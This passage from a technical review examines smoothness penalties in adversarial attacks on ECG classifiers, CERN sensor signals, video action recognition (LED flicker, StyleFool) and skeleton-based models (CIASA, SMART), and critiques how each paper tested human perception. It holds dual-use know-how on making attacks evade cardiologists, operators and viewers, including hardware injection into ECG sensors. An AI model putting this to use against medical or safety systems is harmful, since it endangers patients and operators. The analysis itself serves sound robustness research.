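Gaussian averaging has a similar gap, because averaging over equal numbers of neighbours on both sides leaves a straight line unchanged except near the ends. But Han and colleagues also kept θ within ±10, so their perturbation could not drift by more than 20 in total. Chen and colleagues set no such limit in this attack.

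People would probably not mind a drifting ECG much. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) lists baseline wander, a slow vertical displacement of the whole trace, among the common kinds of noise in ECGs and attributes it to the placement of the electrodes. A cardiologist could therefore find a drift plausible, even if they would easily see it next to the original. The drift could also be useless to the attacker, because recording devices often filter baseline wander out. The smoothness measure's failure to penalize a ramp is a flaw, but it may have had little effect on the results. Chen and colleagues do not report how much their perturbations drifted.

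### Crowd workers compare the penalties

Chen and colleagues compared three penalties: size alone (the sum of the squared changes), smoothness alone, and smoothness plus a small multiple of size. All three attacks nearly always succeeded. The lowest success rate for any combination of true and target label was 95%, with the size penalty alone. This comparison is therefore fairer than Koren and colleagues', because a weaker attack can't explain how the smoother recordings look.

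Fifty-seven workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, compared the recordings. Each time, a worker saw an original ECG and two altered versions made under different penalties, and chose the one closer to the original. There were 600 such sets for each of the three comparisons, and five workers judged each set, for a total of 9,000 judgements. Workers chose the version made with the smoothness penalty alone over the one made with the size penalty alone in 81.34% of the sets, and the version made with a mixture of the two over size alone in 84%. They chose smoothness alone over the mixture in 59.67%.

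These percentages count majorities among five workers, so they overstate how much individual people agreed. In the comparison of smoothness with size, at least four of the five workers chose smoothness in 58.67% of the sets, and exactly three did in another 22.67%. Between 64% and 78% of the individual votes therefore went to smoothness, which is still a clear preference. In the comparison of smoothness with the mixture, the range is 52% to 61%, and more than half the sets split three to two, compared with about 63% if all the workers had been guessing. The preference for smoothness alone over the mixture is statistically solid because there were so many sets, but it is slight.

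The smoothness penalty doesn't penalize a steady ramp, so it can let a perturbation drift. Adding a size term penalizes drift, but the workers slightly preferred the recordings made without one. If those perturbations did drift, that didn't put people off.

The workers only ranked the attacks, so the top-ranked one might still have looked obviously different from the original. Han and colleagues tested this more directly, but with two people instead of 57.

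### Cardiologists asked for a diagnosis

Chen and colleagues also invited three cardiologists, with the stated aim of finding out whether the changes would arouse suspicion. They took 12 recordings, six normal, three with atrial fibrillation and three with another abnormal rhythm. Each came in four versions: the original and one altered version for each penalty. The 48 recordings were in random order, and the cardiologists sorted them into the four classes. In every case, each cardiologist gave the altered recording the same label as its original. That is 108 judgements without a single change. (One cardiologist disagreed with the dataset about an original recording, reading atrial fibrillation as another rhythm.)

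The cardiologists' consistency is strong evidence that the altered recordings keep their meaning, at least for these 12. It doesn't support the smoothness penalty, because they were just as consistent on recordings made with the size penalty alone, which contained improbable little peaks. They based their diagnoses on the intervals between the tall spikes, and most of the changes were in the valleys between those spikes. Han and colleagues similarly say that people in general read ECGs by coarse features, such as the spacing of beats, that small perturbations barely change.

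Chen and colleagues report that the cardiologists noticed the subtle perturbations but attributed them to instrument noise. The recordings were therefore perceptibly altered but plausible, which fits the paper's conclusion that the attack did not arouse suspicion. But Chen and colleagues asked the cardiologists about heart rhythm, and a doctor who has been told that some of the recordings are forgeries will look at noise differently.

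Diagnosing an ECG and recognising a fake one are separate skills, as a test of simulated ECGs shows. For *MedalCare-XL*, a collection of ECGs computed from models of the heart, two clinicians judged 200 recordings, half measured from patients and half simulated. They correctly told which was which in 83% of cases but named the right disease in only 50.5% (62% of the measured recordings and 39% of the simulated ones). Chen's cardiologists might also have been able to pick out the altered recordings if asked.

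### When the perturbation has to pass through hardware

Smoothness matters less to an attacker if no one will look at the recording. Ono and colleagues built a device that injects a signal into an ECG sensor while it is recording, and attacked a system that cuts the recording into single heartbeats and classifies each one. Chen and colleagues had already designed a perturbation to work from any starting point in the recording and to survive the filters in ECG devices, but they tested it only in software.

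Ono and colleagues dropped the penalty on the perturbation's overall size, and their perturbations were larger and less smooth than Chen's. They still limited the waveform's height, because large spikes would make the software count heartbeats that weren't there. In effect, they chose the limit to suit the beat-detection software, which checks for something quite different from what a cardiologist sees. The device altered the diagnosis in 3 to 5 of 40 attempts, compared with a success rate of up to 65.4% during training on a computer.

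### Smooth attacks on other time series

Many time series have no expert readers. People's answers are often the gold standard for images, but Pialla and colleagues point out that this does not work for time series in general, which are harder to interpret by looking. Few people could say, for example, what class of household a curve of electricity use came from. Researchers can ask people whether an altered curve looks different or odd, but they often cannot say whether it keeps its meaning.

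The attack that Pialla and colleagues developed, first published in 2022, penalises both the size of δ and

λ · Σ |δ(t+1) − δ(t)|

Statisticians call this a fused lasso. It removes the sawtooth but, like the unsquared penalty on a single joint, does not prevent an occasional sharp step. Such penalties tend to produce flat stretches with sudden steps between them.

Pialla and colleagues measured smoothness by the average squared second difference, which is not the formula their attack optimised. This makes the score a more independent check, though an attack with a squared penalty on second differences would probably have scored better. As they note, the measure is zero for any straight line, so like Chen's variance it does not detect drift, but it does penalise jumps.

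They tested the attack on 128 time series datasets. Overall, it succeeded about as often as the standard iterative attack, and its perturbations were smaller on most datasets. But it succeeded less often on almost every dataset than the same attack without the smoothness term. They suggest that spikes and sawtooth patterns help fool the classifier, so the attack fails more often without them, especially where the classes are very distinct or the original curves are smooth.

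Chen and colleagues reported a near-perfect success rate with a smoothness penalty, which seems to contradict this. The difference probably comes from how the two attacks handle recordings that are hard to attack. Chen's search requires the wrong diagnosis and then makes the perturbation as smooth as it can, so a hard recording gets a rougher or bigger perturbation. Pialla's search gives smoothness a fixed weight, so it may fail on a hard recording. The smoothness penalty therefore lowers the success rate in Pialla's design and makes the change more visible in Chen's.

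Pialla and colleagues conclude that smoother perturbations are harder to see with the naked eye. They recruited no viewers, and their evidence, which they describe as qualitative, consists of examples for the reader to look at. Like the pair of drawings in the study of two-person movement, these examples show a sawtooth that anyone can see, but don't establish how noticeable the smoothed version is.

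Not all later attacks smooth the perturbation. Gu and colleagues confine it to the short stretch of the series that best distinguishes one class from another. Baronov and colleagues list smoothness among the constraints an attack on time series must respect, but their main attack generates the perturbation with a neural network and takes only the sign of its output. Every value therefore moves by exactly +ε or −ε, which produces the same square blocks that Han and colleagues set out to avoid in 2019. A variant that learns to imitate the iterative attack allows values in between. Baronov and colleagues suggest that further training could teach the generator to produce smoother perturbations.

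### Particle accelerator signals, 2026

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, found that smoothness can arise in an attack that does not require it, though they use the word in a different sense. They studied a classifier at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where operators rotate a bent crystal until it steers stray particles out of the beam. Two sensors record the particle losses as the crystal turns. The classifier uses the latest window of these signals to estimate the probability that the crystal is aligned, and makes a new estimate each time the window moves forward by one measurement. Operators watch the resulting probability curve.

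Fink and colleagues call an attack smooth if these probabilities change little from one window to the next. Their definition does not restrict how the perturbation itself changes over time. They reason that operators look at trends, so they would be suspicious of a probability that fluctuates wildly.

The attack perturbed one recorded scan over 16 consecutive windows. It aimed only to lower the classifier's confidence that the crystal was aligned, with no smoothness term. The probabilities still changed smoothly, and the classification switched from alignment to an undesirable partial effect and stayed there. Overlap between the windows probably explains most of this. Successive windows differ by a single new measurement, and the perturbation of the shared measurements is the same in both, so the classifier's output is unlikely to jump.

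Their limits on the perturbation come from the equipment. Real sensor signals contain electronic noise that varies independently from one measurement to the next, and beam fluctuations that affect both sensors together, so they allow the attack a large shared part and a small separate part for each sensor. A smoothness penalty on δ might be a mistake here, because the electronic noise is rough and a smooth perturbation could look odder than a rough one.

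Fink and colleagues also show why Chen and colleagues were right to respect normalisation. The CERN classifier rescales every window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When Fink and colleagues used a standard attack tool to alter the rescaled values directly, the classifier appeared to withstand the attack on only 9.5% of the test windows. But many of the altered windows could not have come out of the rescaling step. When they ran each altered window through the real pipeline and checked it against their limits, the figure rose to 76.7%.

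Fink and colleagues describe the rest of the trace as visually unchanged, but they base this on one plot, and no operator judged the altered scan. The people whose suspicion they wanted to avoid are a small group of specialists who could be asked to judge it.

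## Video: penalising flicker in an added colour shift

An attacker can hide a perturbation in a video by making it look like a change in the scene's light. The whole frame becomes uniformly redder, by a slight amount, for a twenty-fifth of a second, then slightly darker, and so on. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) built such an attack in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021. Their perturbation consists of three curves over time, one each for red, green and blue, so a smoothness penalty can act on it much as it acts on a heart trace. But viewers see the curves as pulsing light, and scientists have studied for more than a century how well people see pulsing light.

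The main target was I3D, a model that classifies a short clip as one of 400 human actions, such as juggling or ironing. It takes 90 frames at a time, so an attacker who adds one offset per colour per frame has only 270 numbers to choose, whatever the size of the picture.

### Thickness and roughness

Pony and colleagues add two penalties to the attacker's objective, both acting on δ. For a clip of T frames, with the sums running over all frames and all three colours, they are

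thickness: D₁ = (1/3T) · Σ δ(t)²

roughness: D₂ = (1/3T) · Σ [ (δ(t+1) − δ(t))² + (δ(t+1) − 2δ(t) + δ(t−1))² ]

Thickness penalises the size of the offset, regardless of its order in time. Roughness adds the squared first and second differences. Pony and colleagues expect the first difference to capture what viewers perceive as flicker, and the second to capture spikes and other sudden changes of trend. Here are both penalties for four patterns in one colour over six frames.

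| Offset δ | Thickness D₁ | Roughness D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant tint: 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Flicker: 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 20 |
| Spike: 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 48 |
| Ramp: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9.2 | 17 |

The ramp gets a high penalty because the formula treats the last frame as a neighbour of the first, so the drop from 5 back to 0 counts as a jump. The formula therefore penalises a steady drift, which Chen and colleagues' variance measure for heart recordings did not. Treating the frames as a loop also suits an attacker who plays the pattern repeatedly. Because the formula squares the steps, it penalises a sudden change more than a gradual one, unlike Koren and colleagues' penalty on body movement.

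The penalties mostly take effect after the attack has succeeded. In a run that Pony and colleagues describe, the perturbation grew until the model's answer changed at round 40. Once the wrong answer led by a small margin, the adversarial part of the objective dropped to zero, and the penalties shrank and smoothed the pattern until about round 600. Every clip therefore ends up with roughly the least visible pattern, by the penalties' measure, that still produces a wrong answer.

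### From one clip to any clip

The paper reports thickness and roughness in a simpler form than the one it optimises. Reported thickness is the average absolute offset, and reported roughness is the average absolute change from one frame to the next, both as a percentage of the full range of pixel values. Second differences don't appear in the reported figure. On I3D the results were:

| Pattern made for | Clips misclassified | Thickness | Roughness |
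|---|---|---|---|
| One particular clip | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One class of action | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Any clip | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Any clip, from any starting frame | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

On a scale of 256 brightness levels, 1% is between two and three levels and 15.5% is about 40. The first row is an average over hundreds of clips, each with its own pattern.

A universal pattern has to push thousands of different clips over different boundaries between answers with the same 270 numbers, whereas a pattern for one clip only has to push that clip over the nearest boundary. An offset that helps with one clip may do nothing for the next, or even hinder. An offset that works on all of them presumably has a weak effect, which the attacker has to amplify. Results at tighter limits are consistent with this. When Pony and colleagues capped the offset at 5% of the range, the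 universal pattern fooled I3D on 26.2% of clips. The rate rose to 58.4% with a 10% cap and 93% with a 20% cap.

The universal pattern is also rough for its size. If each frame's offset were +15 or −15 with equal probability, the offset and the change between frames would both average 15 in size, close to what the attack produced. Strong flicker disturbs the model even without optimisation. Switching at random between the two extreme values of the 20% pattern fooled I3D on 48% of clips.

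Pony and colleagues played such patterns through a colour-changing LED bulb in a room with a camera. They required extra smoothness here because the bulb needs time to brighten and dim, rather than to hide the flicker from viewers. They concede that people can see the universal pattern in the room, and suggest using it where nobody is watching or where people would notice the flicker without suspecting an attack.

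They did not run a formal test with observers. The paper says the perturbation may be unnoticeable "in some cases" and links to videos so that readers can judge. The closest it comes to a comparison is on a clip of someone juggling, which they picked because it was hard to attack. Penalising only thickness gave a pattern with 2.97% thickness and 4.84% roughness, while penalising only roughness gave 7.45% thickness and 2.20% roughness. They judged the second pattern less noticeable, although its offsets were two and a half times as large.

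### How visible a pulse is at 25 or 30 frames a second

Sensitivity to flicker is the inverse of the smallest contrast people can detect, so a sensitivity of 100 means they can just see a 1% change in the light. In *elaTCSF*, Cai, Bozorgian and colleagues (2025) measured it in 16 participants, using a television. In each trial, a participant saw a steady interval and a flickering one in random order and had to pick the one that flickered. The detection threshold was the contrast at which they were right 75% of the time. Sensitivity peaked at around 8 pulses a second (8 Hz) for every patch size.

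Cai and colleagues also give the formula in an industry standard for displays, which its designers fitted to measurements from 1958:

S(f) = 148.7 · | (1 + 2πif·τ)⁻¹⁵ − 0.882 · (1 + 2πif·1.834τ)⁻¹⁶ |, with τ = 0.00267 seconds

The flicker filter subtracts one blurring filter from another. Slow changes pass through both and largely cancel, while very fast changes pass through neither. People's sensitivity to flicker in spatially uniform light reaches zero near 65 Hz. *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* reproduced this limit, then showed that people can see much faster flicker when the light contains sharp edges.

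Video can't reach those frequencies because one pulse takes at least two frames, one up and one down. The fastest flicker is therefore 12.5 Hz at 25 frames a second and 15 Hz at 30. The table compares patterns of the same average squared size at 25 frames a second, and its penalty column is D₂ divided by D₁.

| Pulses per second | Roughness penalty | Sensitivity from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 38 |
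| 4 | 1.8 | 122 |
| 8 | 11 | 172 |
| 12.5 | 20 | 149 |

An attacker on ordinary video therefore cannot escape notice by making the colour shift flicker too fast for the eye. Even at 15 Hz the formula gives a sensitivity of 122, about three times that at 1 Hz. Above 8 Hz the penalty keeps rising with flicker speed while sensitivity falls, but the fall is modest. It may be smaller still here because the offsets fill the frame, and Cai and colleagues found that sensitivity drops much less above 8 Hz when the flickering area is large.

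The larger mismatch is at low frequencies. At an equal roughness penalty, a 1 Hz pulse can be nearly 13 times as large as an 8 Hz one. People are only about 4.5 times less sensitive to the 1 Hz pulse, so it would be almost three times as visible. An attacker who penalised only roughness could produce a slow pulse that anyone would see.

The thickness penalty corrects most of this. With the equal weights that Pony and colleagues used by default, the 1 Hz pulse can be only 3.3 times as large as the 8 Hz pulse for the same total penalty, which makes it slightly less visible than the 8 Hz pulse. Across all four rows, patterns with equal totals differ in visibility by a factor of a little over two. Together, the two penalties approximate the eye's response to brightness fairly well at this frame rate, probably by coincidence.

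The same curve supports their verdict on the juggling clip. If each pattern were a single regular pulse, its ratio of roughness to thickness would give a frequency of 7.6 Hz for the rougher pattern, almost exactly where people see flicker best, and 1.2 Hz for the smoother one. Multiplying each pattern's size by people's sensitivity at that frequency makes the rougher one about one and a half times as visible. Real patterns mix many frequencies, so this is only an estimate.

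By this estimate, even the patterns made for single clips may be visible. An average offset of 1% with a roughness of 0.83% corresponds to a pulse at about 3.4 Hz that peaks at 1.6% of the range. On a mid-grey picture, that changes the pixel values by about 3%, while the formula puts the threshold for seeing a change in light at around 1%. Viewers would probably notice the pulse on a blank grey screen but might miss it in a clip of a juggler, where movement and detail compete for their attention. Only a test with viewers can show whether they do.

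The offsets can raise red while lowering green, which changes the hue but not the brightness. In *Temporal filtering of luminance and chromaticity in macaque visual cortex*, Horwitz (2021) notes that sensitivity peaks near 10 Hz for changes in brightness but at lower frequencies for changes in colour alone. In a test reported in *Electroretinographic responses to periodic stimuli in primates*, a person with normal colour vision detected red-green flicker at 2 Hz about equally well however the two colours were balanced, whereas at 20 Hz sensitivity was lowest when they were equally bright. A slow drift in hue is therefore easier to see than the brightness formula suggests. *castleCSF*, a model of human contrast sensitivity, handles brightness and colour with separate mechanisms, but Pony's penalties treat red, green and blue as three independent curves and do not distinguish changes in hue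 from changes in brightness.

### StyleFool: a large change that stays steady

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *StyleFool*, gave up on small perturbations. Their attack repaints a clip in the colours and textures of another image, chosen to have similar dominant colours, and then adds an ordinary perturbation with a limit of 5%. Repainting each frame separately tends to make a video flicker, so the first stage includes a frame-consistency loss:

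L_temporal = (1/HWC) · O · ‖x′(t+1) − W(x′(t))‖²

W shifts the pixels of the altered frame at time t along the motion measured in the video, and the loss compares the result with the next altered frame. O leaves out areas that were hidden in the earlier frame, and HWC is the number of values in a frame. A ball flying across the picture adds nothing to the loss if its colour stays the same. Because this smoothness penalty on x′ first subtracts the real movement, it avoids plain smoothing's bias against originals with a lot of movement. The second stage has no such term. Cao and colleagues say that adding one might improve consistency but would require more queries to the model.

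Unlike Pony and colleagues, they then tested the clips on viewers, recruiting 160 through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half of the viewers each rated ten altered and ten clean clips from 1, "very unnatural", to 5, "very natural". They gave a favourable rating to 51% of altered clips and 57% of clean ones. Only 15% of the ratings for clean clips were "very natural". Many of the clean clips came from YouTube, and an altered clip's rating can more easily come close to the original's when the original is of poor quality.

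A Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of ranked answers, gave p = 0.07. If viewers found both kinds of clip equally natural, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time. Cao and colleagues could not reject equality at the 5% level and took this as a sign that the altered clips remain comfortable to watch, but they did not run the equivalence test that this inference needs. If anything, the result is mild evidence that the two kinds of clip differ. If all 800 answers for each kind of clip counted and were independent, the gap in favourable ratings would plausibly be between 1 and 11 points.

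The other 80 viewers gave stronger evidence. Each saw ten pairs, an altered clip next to its original, without being told how many of the two were real. They picked only the real clip in 32% of answers and only the altered one in 31%. They called both real in 25%, called neither real in 4%, and were "unable to judge" in 8%. When viewers named exactly one clip as real, they were right 51% of the time, about what guessing would give. This figure is more useful than the 32%, which Cao and colleagues describe as far below random guessing, because that comparison depends on how one counts chance with five possible answers.

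This makes the clips plausible but not imperceptible. Cao and colleagues call the changes "observable but imperceptible", meaning that viewers can see the changed colours without taking the clip for a fake. The changes are large, with reported pixel errors that work out at roughly 29 to 58 levels out of 255, about the size of the universal flicker pattern's average offset of 40. Viewers may well accept a steady change where they would reject a flickering one, but nobody showed the flickering clips to the same viewers. Cao and colleagues also did not run their attack without the frame-consistency loss, so the careful choice of colours may be what makes the clips plausible.

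The loss was also meant to get past software that checks whether neighbouring frames agree. On one model, a checker called AdvIT scored 92% to 99% at separating clips made by three earlier attacks from clean ones, but 54% to 58% on StyleFool's clips, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Continuity by construction, 2025 and 2026

An attacker can avoid flicker by adding the same pattern to every frame. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), four action-recognition models classified between 0.3% and 8.3% of clips correctly under an ordinary frame-by-frame perturbation, and between 8.3% and 27.5% under a static one. The static attack was weaker but still fooled the models on most clips. In the same study, the flickering attack left the models 29% to 37% accurate. Shuffling the order of nearby frames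 restored accuracy to between 71% and 83%, so the flickering attack depends heavily on its exact timing.

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the static design, copying a pattern from one frame of another video onto every frame of the target. The first and second differences of δ are therefore zero, except where values are clipped at the darkest and brightest levels. A fixed pattern over a moving scene can still be noticeable, like dirt on a lens when the camera pans. Tang and colleagues base their claim that the result is barely perceptible on computed scores for picture similarity, pixel error and consistency between frames.

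*From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) instead adds a term that rewards dissimilarity between neighbouring frames, on the theory that video models rely on continuity. The term measures dissimilarity in the model's internal representation of each frame, so it neither requires the pixels to flicker nor prevents them from doing so.

Smoothness can also help a perturbation survive processing. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) studies perturbations that people add to their own videos to stop others from feeding the videos to generative models. It measures what share of the disruption remains after neighbouring frames are averaged or fast changes are filtered out. Averaging two frames cancels offsets of +1 and −1 but preserves a steady offset. One filter keeps only the slowest components of a clip. On 90 frames at 25 a second, it would remove everything faster than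 about 2 Hz, including the flicker that people see best, and leave the slow pulses.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlAttack*, published in March, leave the pixels alone. They attack image-to-video models, which turn a still picture into a clip in which an object follows a path set by the user. The attacker alters the path by choosing a velocity v for each frame and adding up the velocities so far:

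u(t) = v(1) + v(2) + … + v(t), with altered path = original path + u(t)

Xu and colleagues say this makes the change continuous by design. The continuity comes from building the velocities out of a few slow cosine waves. Summing velocities isn't enough, because any path is the sum of its own steps, and velocities of 0, 0, 60, 0 make the path jump by 60 in one frame. Like the averaging that Han and colleagues built into their heart-recording attack, the cosine restriction rules out rough solutions before the search begins. It still allows drift, since a steady velocity of 1 per frame moves the path by 20 after 20 frames.

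Smoothness seems to strengthen this attack, whereas the penalty Pialla and colleagues tested usually weakened their attack on time series. On one model, the full method succeeded on 92% of clips with access to the model's internals and 85% without it. When Xu and colleagues chose the changes for each frame independently, these rates fell to 35% and 22%. The definition of success is lenient, though, because any increase in the object's distance from the requested path counts. Across four models, that distance was 26 to 28 before the attack, 33 to 36 after an attack with full access, and 29 to 31 after one without that access.

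Xu and colleagues assess visual quality with example frames and two automatic scores, FID for images and FVD for video, which measure how far generated material lies from a reference set. According to the abstract, FID changes by at most 6 and FVD by at most 130, but in the results FID rises by 12 on one model and FVD falls by 454 on another. Lower is better, so in the second case the attacked videos scored better than the clean ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the shift in FVD to changed motion, not visual flaws, which suggests that FVD is a poor guide to whether the motion looks right.

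The main text reports no test with viewers. Such a test would need both people who see only the finished clip and users who drew the path. The first group could say whether the movement looks natural, and it might, because an object can move smoothly to the wrong place. The second group could say whether the object went where it should have.

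## Action recognition from skeletons: penalising acceleration or copying it

An action-recognition model takes a skeleton sequence and names the action in it, such as drinking or kicking. Two attacks on such models, both from 2019, penalise acceleration differently. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019) introduces CIASA, the Constrained Iterative Attack for Skeleton Actions, which penalises all acceleration in the altered movement x′. *SMART* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) penalises only the difference between the altered movement's acceleration and the original's. The viewing tests discussed earlier come from the 2021 version of *SMART*, presented at CVPR. The CIASA paper reports no tests with viewers.

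### CIASA: keeping the altered movement smooth

CIASA's main target was ST-GCN, a network that treats a movement as a graph. Each joint in each frame is a node. Links run along the bones, and also from each joint to the same joint in the next frame. Liu and colleagues restrict the attack in four ways. No joint may move further than ε along any axis, bones must keep their lengths, the movement must stay smooth, and every pose must look like one a body could take up. The objective is

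L = L_pred + 10 · (L_smooth + L_adv)

L_pred is low when the network gives the label the attacker chose, and L_smooth is the smoothness penalty. L_adv comes from a second network, which is trained during the attack to tell altered poses from recorded ones. This second network sees only the angles between the larger bones, one frame at a time, so it can learn which combinations of angles occur in real bodies but not how one pose follows another.

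After each step of the search, the attack clips every joint back to within ε and then corrects the bone lengths. It works outwards from the root of the skeleton, sliding each joint along its bone until the bone has its recorded length and shifting the joints beyond it by the same amount. This correction treats each frame separately, so it could reintroduce a little of the roughness that the penalty removed.

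Liu and colleagues print the smoothness penalty as

L_smooth = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ( x′(t+1) − 2x′(t) + x′(t−1) )

summed over frames and joints. Taken literally, this would hardly penalise anything, because it has no square or absolute value and upward accelerations cancel downward ones. The second differences of a single-frame leap, such as 6, −12 and 6, add up to zero. For any sequence the sum reduces to the last step minus the first step, whatever happens in between. The code presumably used the size of the acceleration instead. That is how the term appears in *VNect* (2017), the system from which Liu and colleagues took the idea.

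*VNect* estimates a person's 3D pose from an ordinary camera. Estimating each frame separately produces small errors that make the figure tremble. The penalty on acceleration suppresses the trembling, so it mostly removes movement that the person never made. An attacker, however, starts from a finished recording, where much of the acceleration is real.

The attack needed only small changes. Liu and colleagues describe an ε of 0.02 as a twentieth of the average skeleton's height, which is 8.5 cm for someone 1.70 m tall. At ε = 0.012, or about 5 cm, ST-GCN assigned more than 99% of movements the label it had originally ranked least likely. At 0.004, or under 2 cm, it still did so for 78% to 89% of them.

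Liu and colleagues also tried an attack on the legs alone, with limits that grow from the hips to the feet. The limit for the feet was 0.25, which on the same scale is more than a metre. In their example, the network classified a cheering person as "kicking". They concede that the change is noticeable but call it semantically imperceptible, arguing that people recognise cheering by the arms. In the terms used here, they claim that the attack preserves meaning. A labelling test could have checked this, and viewers might well have seen a kick too.

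Their evidence for the smoothness penalty is a drawing of two altered movements, one made with the penalty and one without. The one made with the penalty looks smoother, and it still succeeded as an attack, since both versions changed the classifier's label from "drink" to "jump up". Otherwise the comparison has the same weakness as Koren and colleagues' drawings of two-person movement.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the changes survive conversion to video and back. They rendered 240 movements altered by the legs-only method as realistic clips of people, recovered the skeletons with *VNect* and classified them with ST-GCN. It classified 38.9% correctly, against 53.3% for unaltered movements that had gone through the same process. *VNect* smooths the skeletons it recovers, so the surviving changes were not just fine jitter. But the attack allowed large leg movements, and without a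 control that moved the legs at random, it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the attack's design.

### What the penalty does to a jump

Plain smoothing lets an attack lower its penalty by flattening a jump. To see where the discount comes from, write D² for the second difference as before, and assume that the penalty sums squares:

Σ (D²x′)² = Σ (D²x)² + 2 Σ (D²x · D²δ) + Σ (D²δ)²

The attacker can't change Σ (D²x)², because the original is fixed, and Σ (D²δ)² is what SMART's derivative matching penalises. So the only real difference between penalising acceleration and copying it is the product 2 Σ (D²x · D²δ). This product is negative when the perturbation opposes the body's own acceleration, so plain smoothing gives a lower penalty to changes that soften the movement and a higher one to changes that sharpen it.

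In mid-jump a body accelerates downwards at 9.8 m/s², which at 30 frames a second is a second difference in position of about −1.09 cm. An acceleration penalty squares this, so the unperturbed motion already has a penalty of 1.19 cm² per frame. A perturbation that adds +0.3 cm to the second difference softens the fall and lowers the penalty to 0.62 cm², while one that adds −0.3 cm raises it to 1.93 cm². Derivative matching penalises only the change in the second difference, so it gives 0.09 cm² in both cases.

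ε limits how much the attack can flatten a movement. With an ε of 4 cm, the attack can lower the top of a 30 cm jump by 4 cm and raise the bottom by 4 cm. The hips would then rise 22 cm in the same half second, as they would if gravity were about a quarter weaker. A viewer who could compare the result with the original would have a good chance of noticing, though this depends on the viewer and the movement.

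Wang and colleagues reject plain smoothing because it dampens jumps, but the paper they cite for this, by the same lead author, doesn't quite support them. In *Spatio-temporal Manifold Learning for Human Motions via Long-horizon Modeling*, Wang, Ho and colleagues (2019) trained a network to generate movement and penalised acceleration. They write that the penalty "does not overly dampen the motion dynamics", and they found that adding it brought the generated movements closer to real ones.

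The two statements can both be true because the generating network also had to reproduce recorded movements. If the penalty flattened a jump, the error against the recording pushed the network to restore it. CIASA has no such error term within its limit, so flattening a jump there adds no penalty. The case against plain smoothing in an attack therefore depends more on the arithmetic above than on the cited paper, and neither team measured how much CIASA flattens real jumps.

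### SMART: copying the acceleration

SMART's objective, with the weights Wang and colleagues chose, is

L = 0.4 · A + 0.6 · (0.3 · M + 0.7 · B)

M = 0.6 · ‖x′ − x‖² + 0.4 · ‖D²x′ − D²x‖²

As before, A is small when the model errs. M compares the two movements, with a weight of 0.6 on joint positions and 0.4 on accelerations. B is the squared difference in bone lengths, computed frame by frame because tracking errors make the recorded lengths vary slightly. Overall, positions get 0.108 of the total weight, accelerations 0.072 and bones 0.42, but a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean that a term matters more, because the three quantities differ in size.

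Because D²x′ − D²x equals D²δ, M is a penalty on the size of the perturbation plus a penalty on its roughness. The position term penalises steady drift, which second differences ignore. Wang and colleagues tried derivatives up to the fourth. Combining positions, accelerations and fourth derivatives gave good results, but the fourth derivatives added little. Combining neighbouring derivatives, such as position, velocity and acceleration, constrained the search too tightly.

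SMART sets no fixed limit (ε) on how much a movement can change. Wang and colleagues argue that such a limit needs manual tuning for each dataset and puts too much emphasis on the size of the change. When any wrong label counted as a success, SMART fooled five models on an average of 97% to 99% of movements, depending on the dataset. When the target label was chosen at random, the averages were 72% to 90%.

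In the preprint, Wang and colleagues also gave the joints of the spine double the weight of the others, because they had found in early tests that jitter in the torso spoils a movement more than jitter elsewhere. The weight is squared along with the displacement, so the same displacement is penalised four times as heavily on the spine as on a hand. The 2021 formula omits this weighting. Later work kept acceleration matching, and *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) also applies it to joint angles.

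### A small shake and a large sway

Suppose a hand that should be still shakes up and down, so that its height in centimetres alternates between +1 and −1 from frame to frame. The second difference of its height has magnitude 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 cm. At 30 frames a second, that is an acceleration of 4 · 30² = 3,600 cm/s², or 36 m/s², nearly four times that of a falling stone. If the hand instead sways 5 cm to either side, taking two seconds per cycle, its peak acceleration is (2π · 0.5)² · 0.05, or about 0.5 m/s². The sway moves the hand five times as far with about a seventieth of the acceleration.

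The table shows how different penalties treat the two, averaged over frames, in centimetres and with differences taken from frame to frame.

| Change to a still hand | Size, squared | Acceleration, squared | SMART's mix (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm shake on alternate frames | 1 | 16 | 7.0 |
| 5 cm sway, half a cycle a second | 12.5 | 0.0015 | 7.5 |

An attacker who penalises only size will choose the shake, because its penalty is less than a tenth of the sway's. Penalising only acceleration makes the sway's penalty less than a ten-thousandth of the shake's, so the attacker will choose the sway and keep enlarging it until it reaches ε. With SMART's weights the two penalties are almost the same, so the attacker picks whichever does more to fool the model.

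The balance depends on how fast the perturbation oscillates. At 30 frames a second, SMART's acceleration term adds less than 10% to the cost of any change slower than 3 cycles a second. The two terms contribute equally at about 5.6 cycles a second, and at 15, the fastest oscillation that this frame rate can show, a change costs nearly 12 times as much as a slow one of the same size. In effect SMART limits the size of slow changes and the roughness of fast ones. (These figures would shift with the frame rate. At 15 frames a second, the rate of Koren and colleagues' recordings, the 1 cm shake would have an acceleration of only 9 m/s².)

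A viewer would probably find the sway much milder than the shake, since people sway anyway and hands don't normally vibrate 15 times a second. But a 5 cm shift may be easy to spot when the original is shown alongside. In that case the sway would look plausible but still be noticeable. Wang and colleagues tested for both plausibility and imperceptibility.

### Which versions viewers found more natural

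Wang and colleagues recruited 41 people aged 18 to 37 for their studies. For the preference test, they made four versions of the attack. One used the full SMART objective, and three reduced versions penalised size alone, size plus acceleration difference, or size plus bone-length difference.

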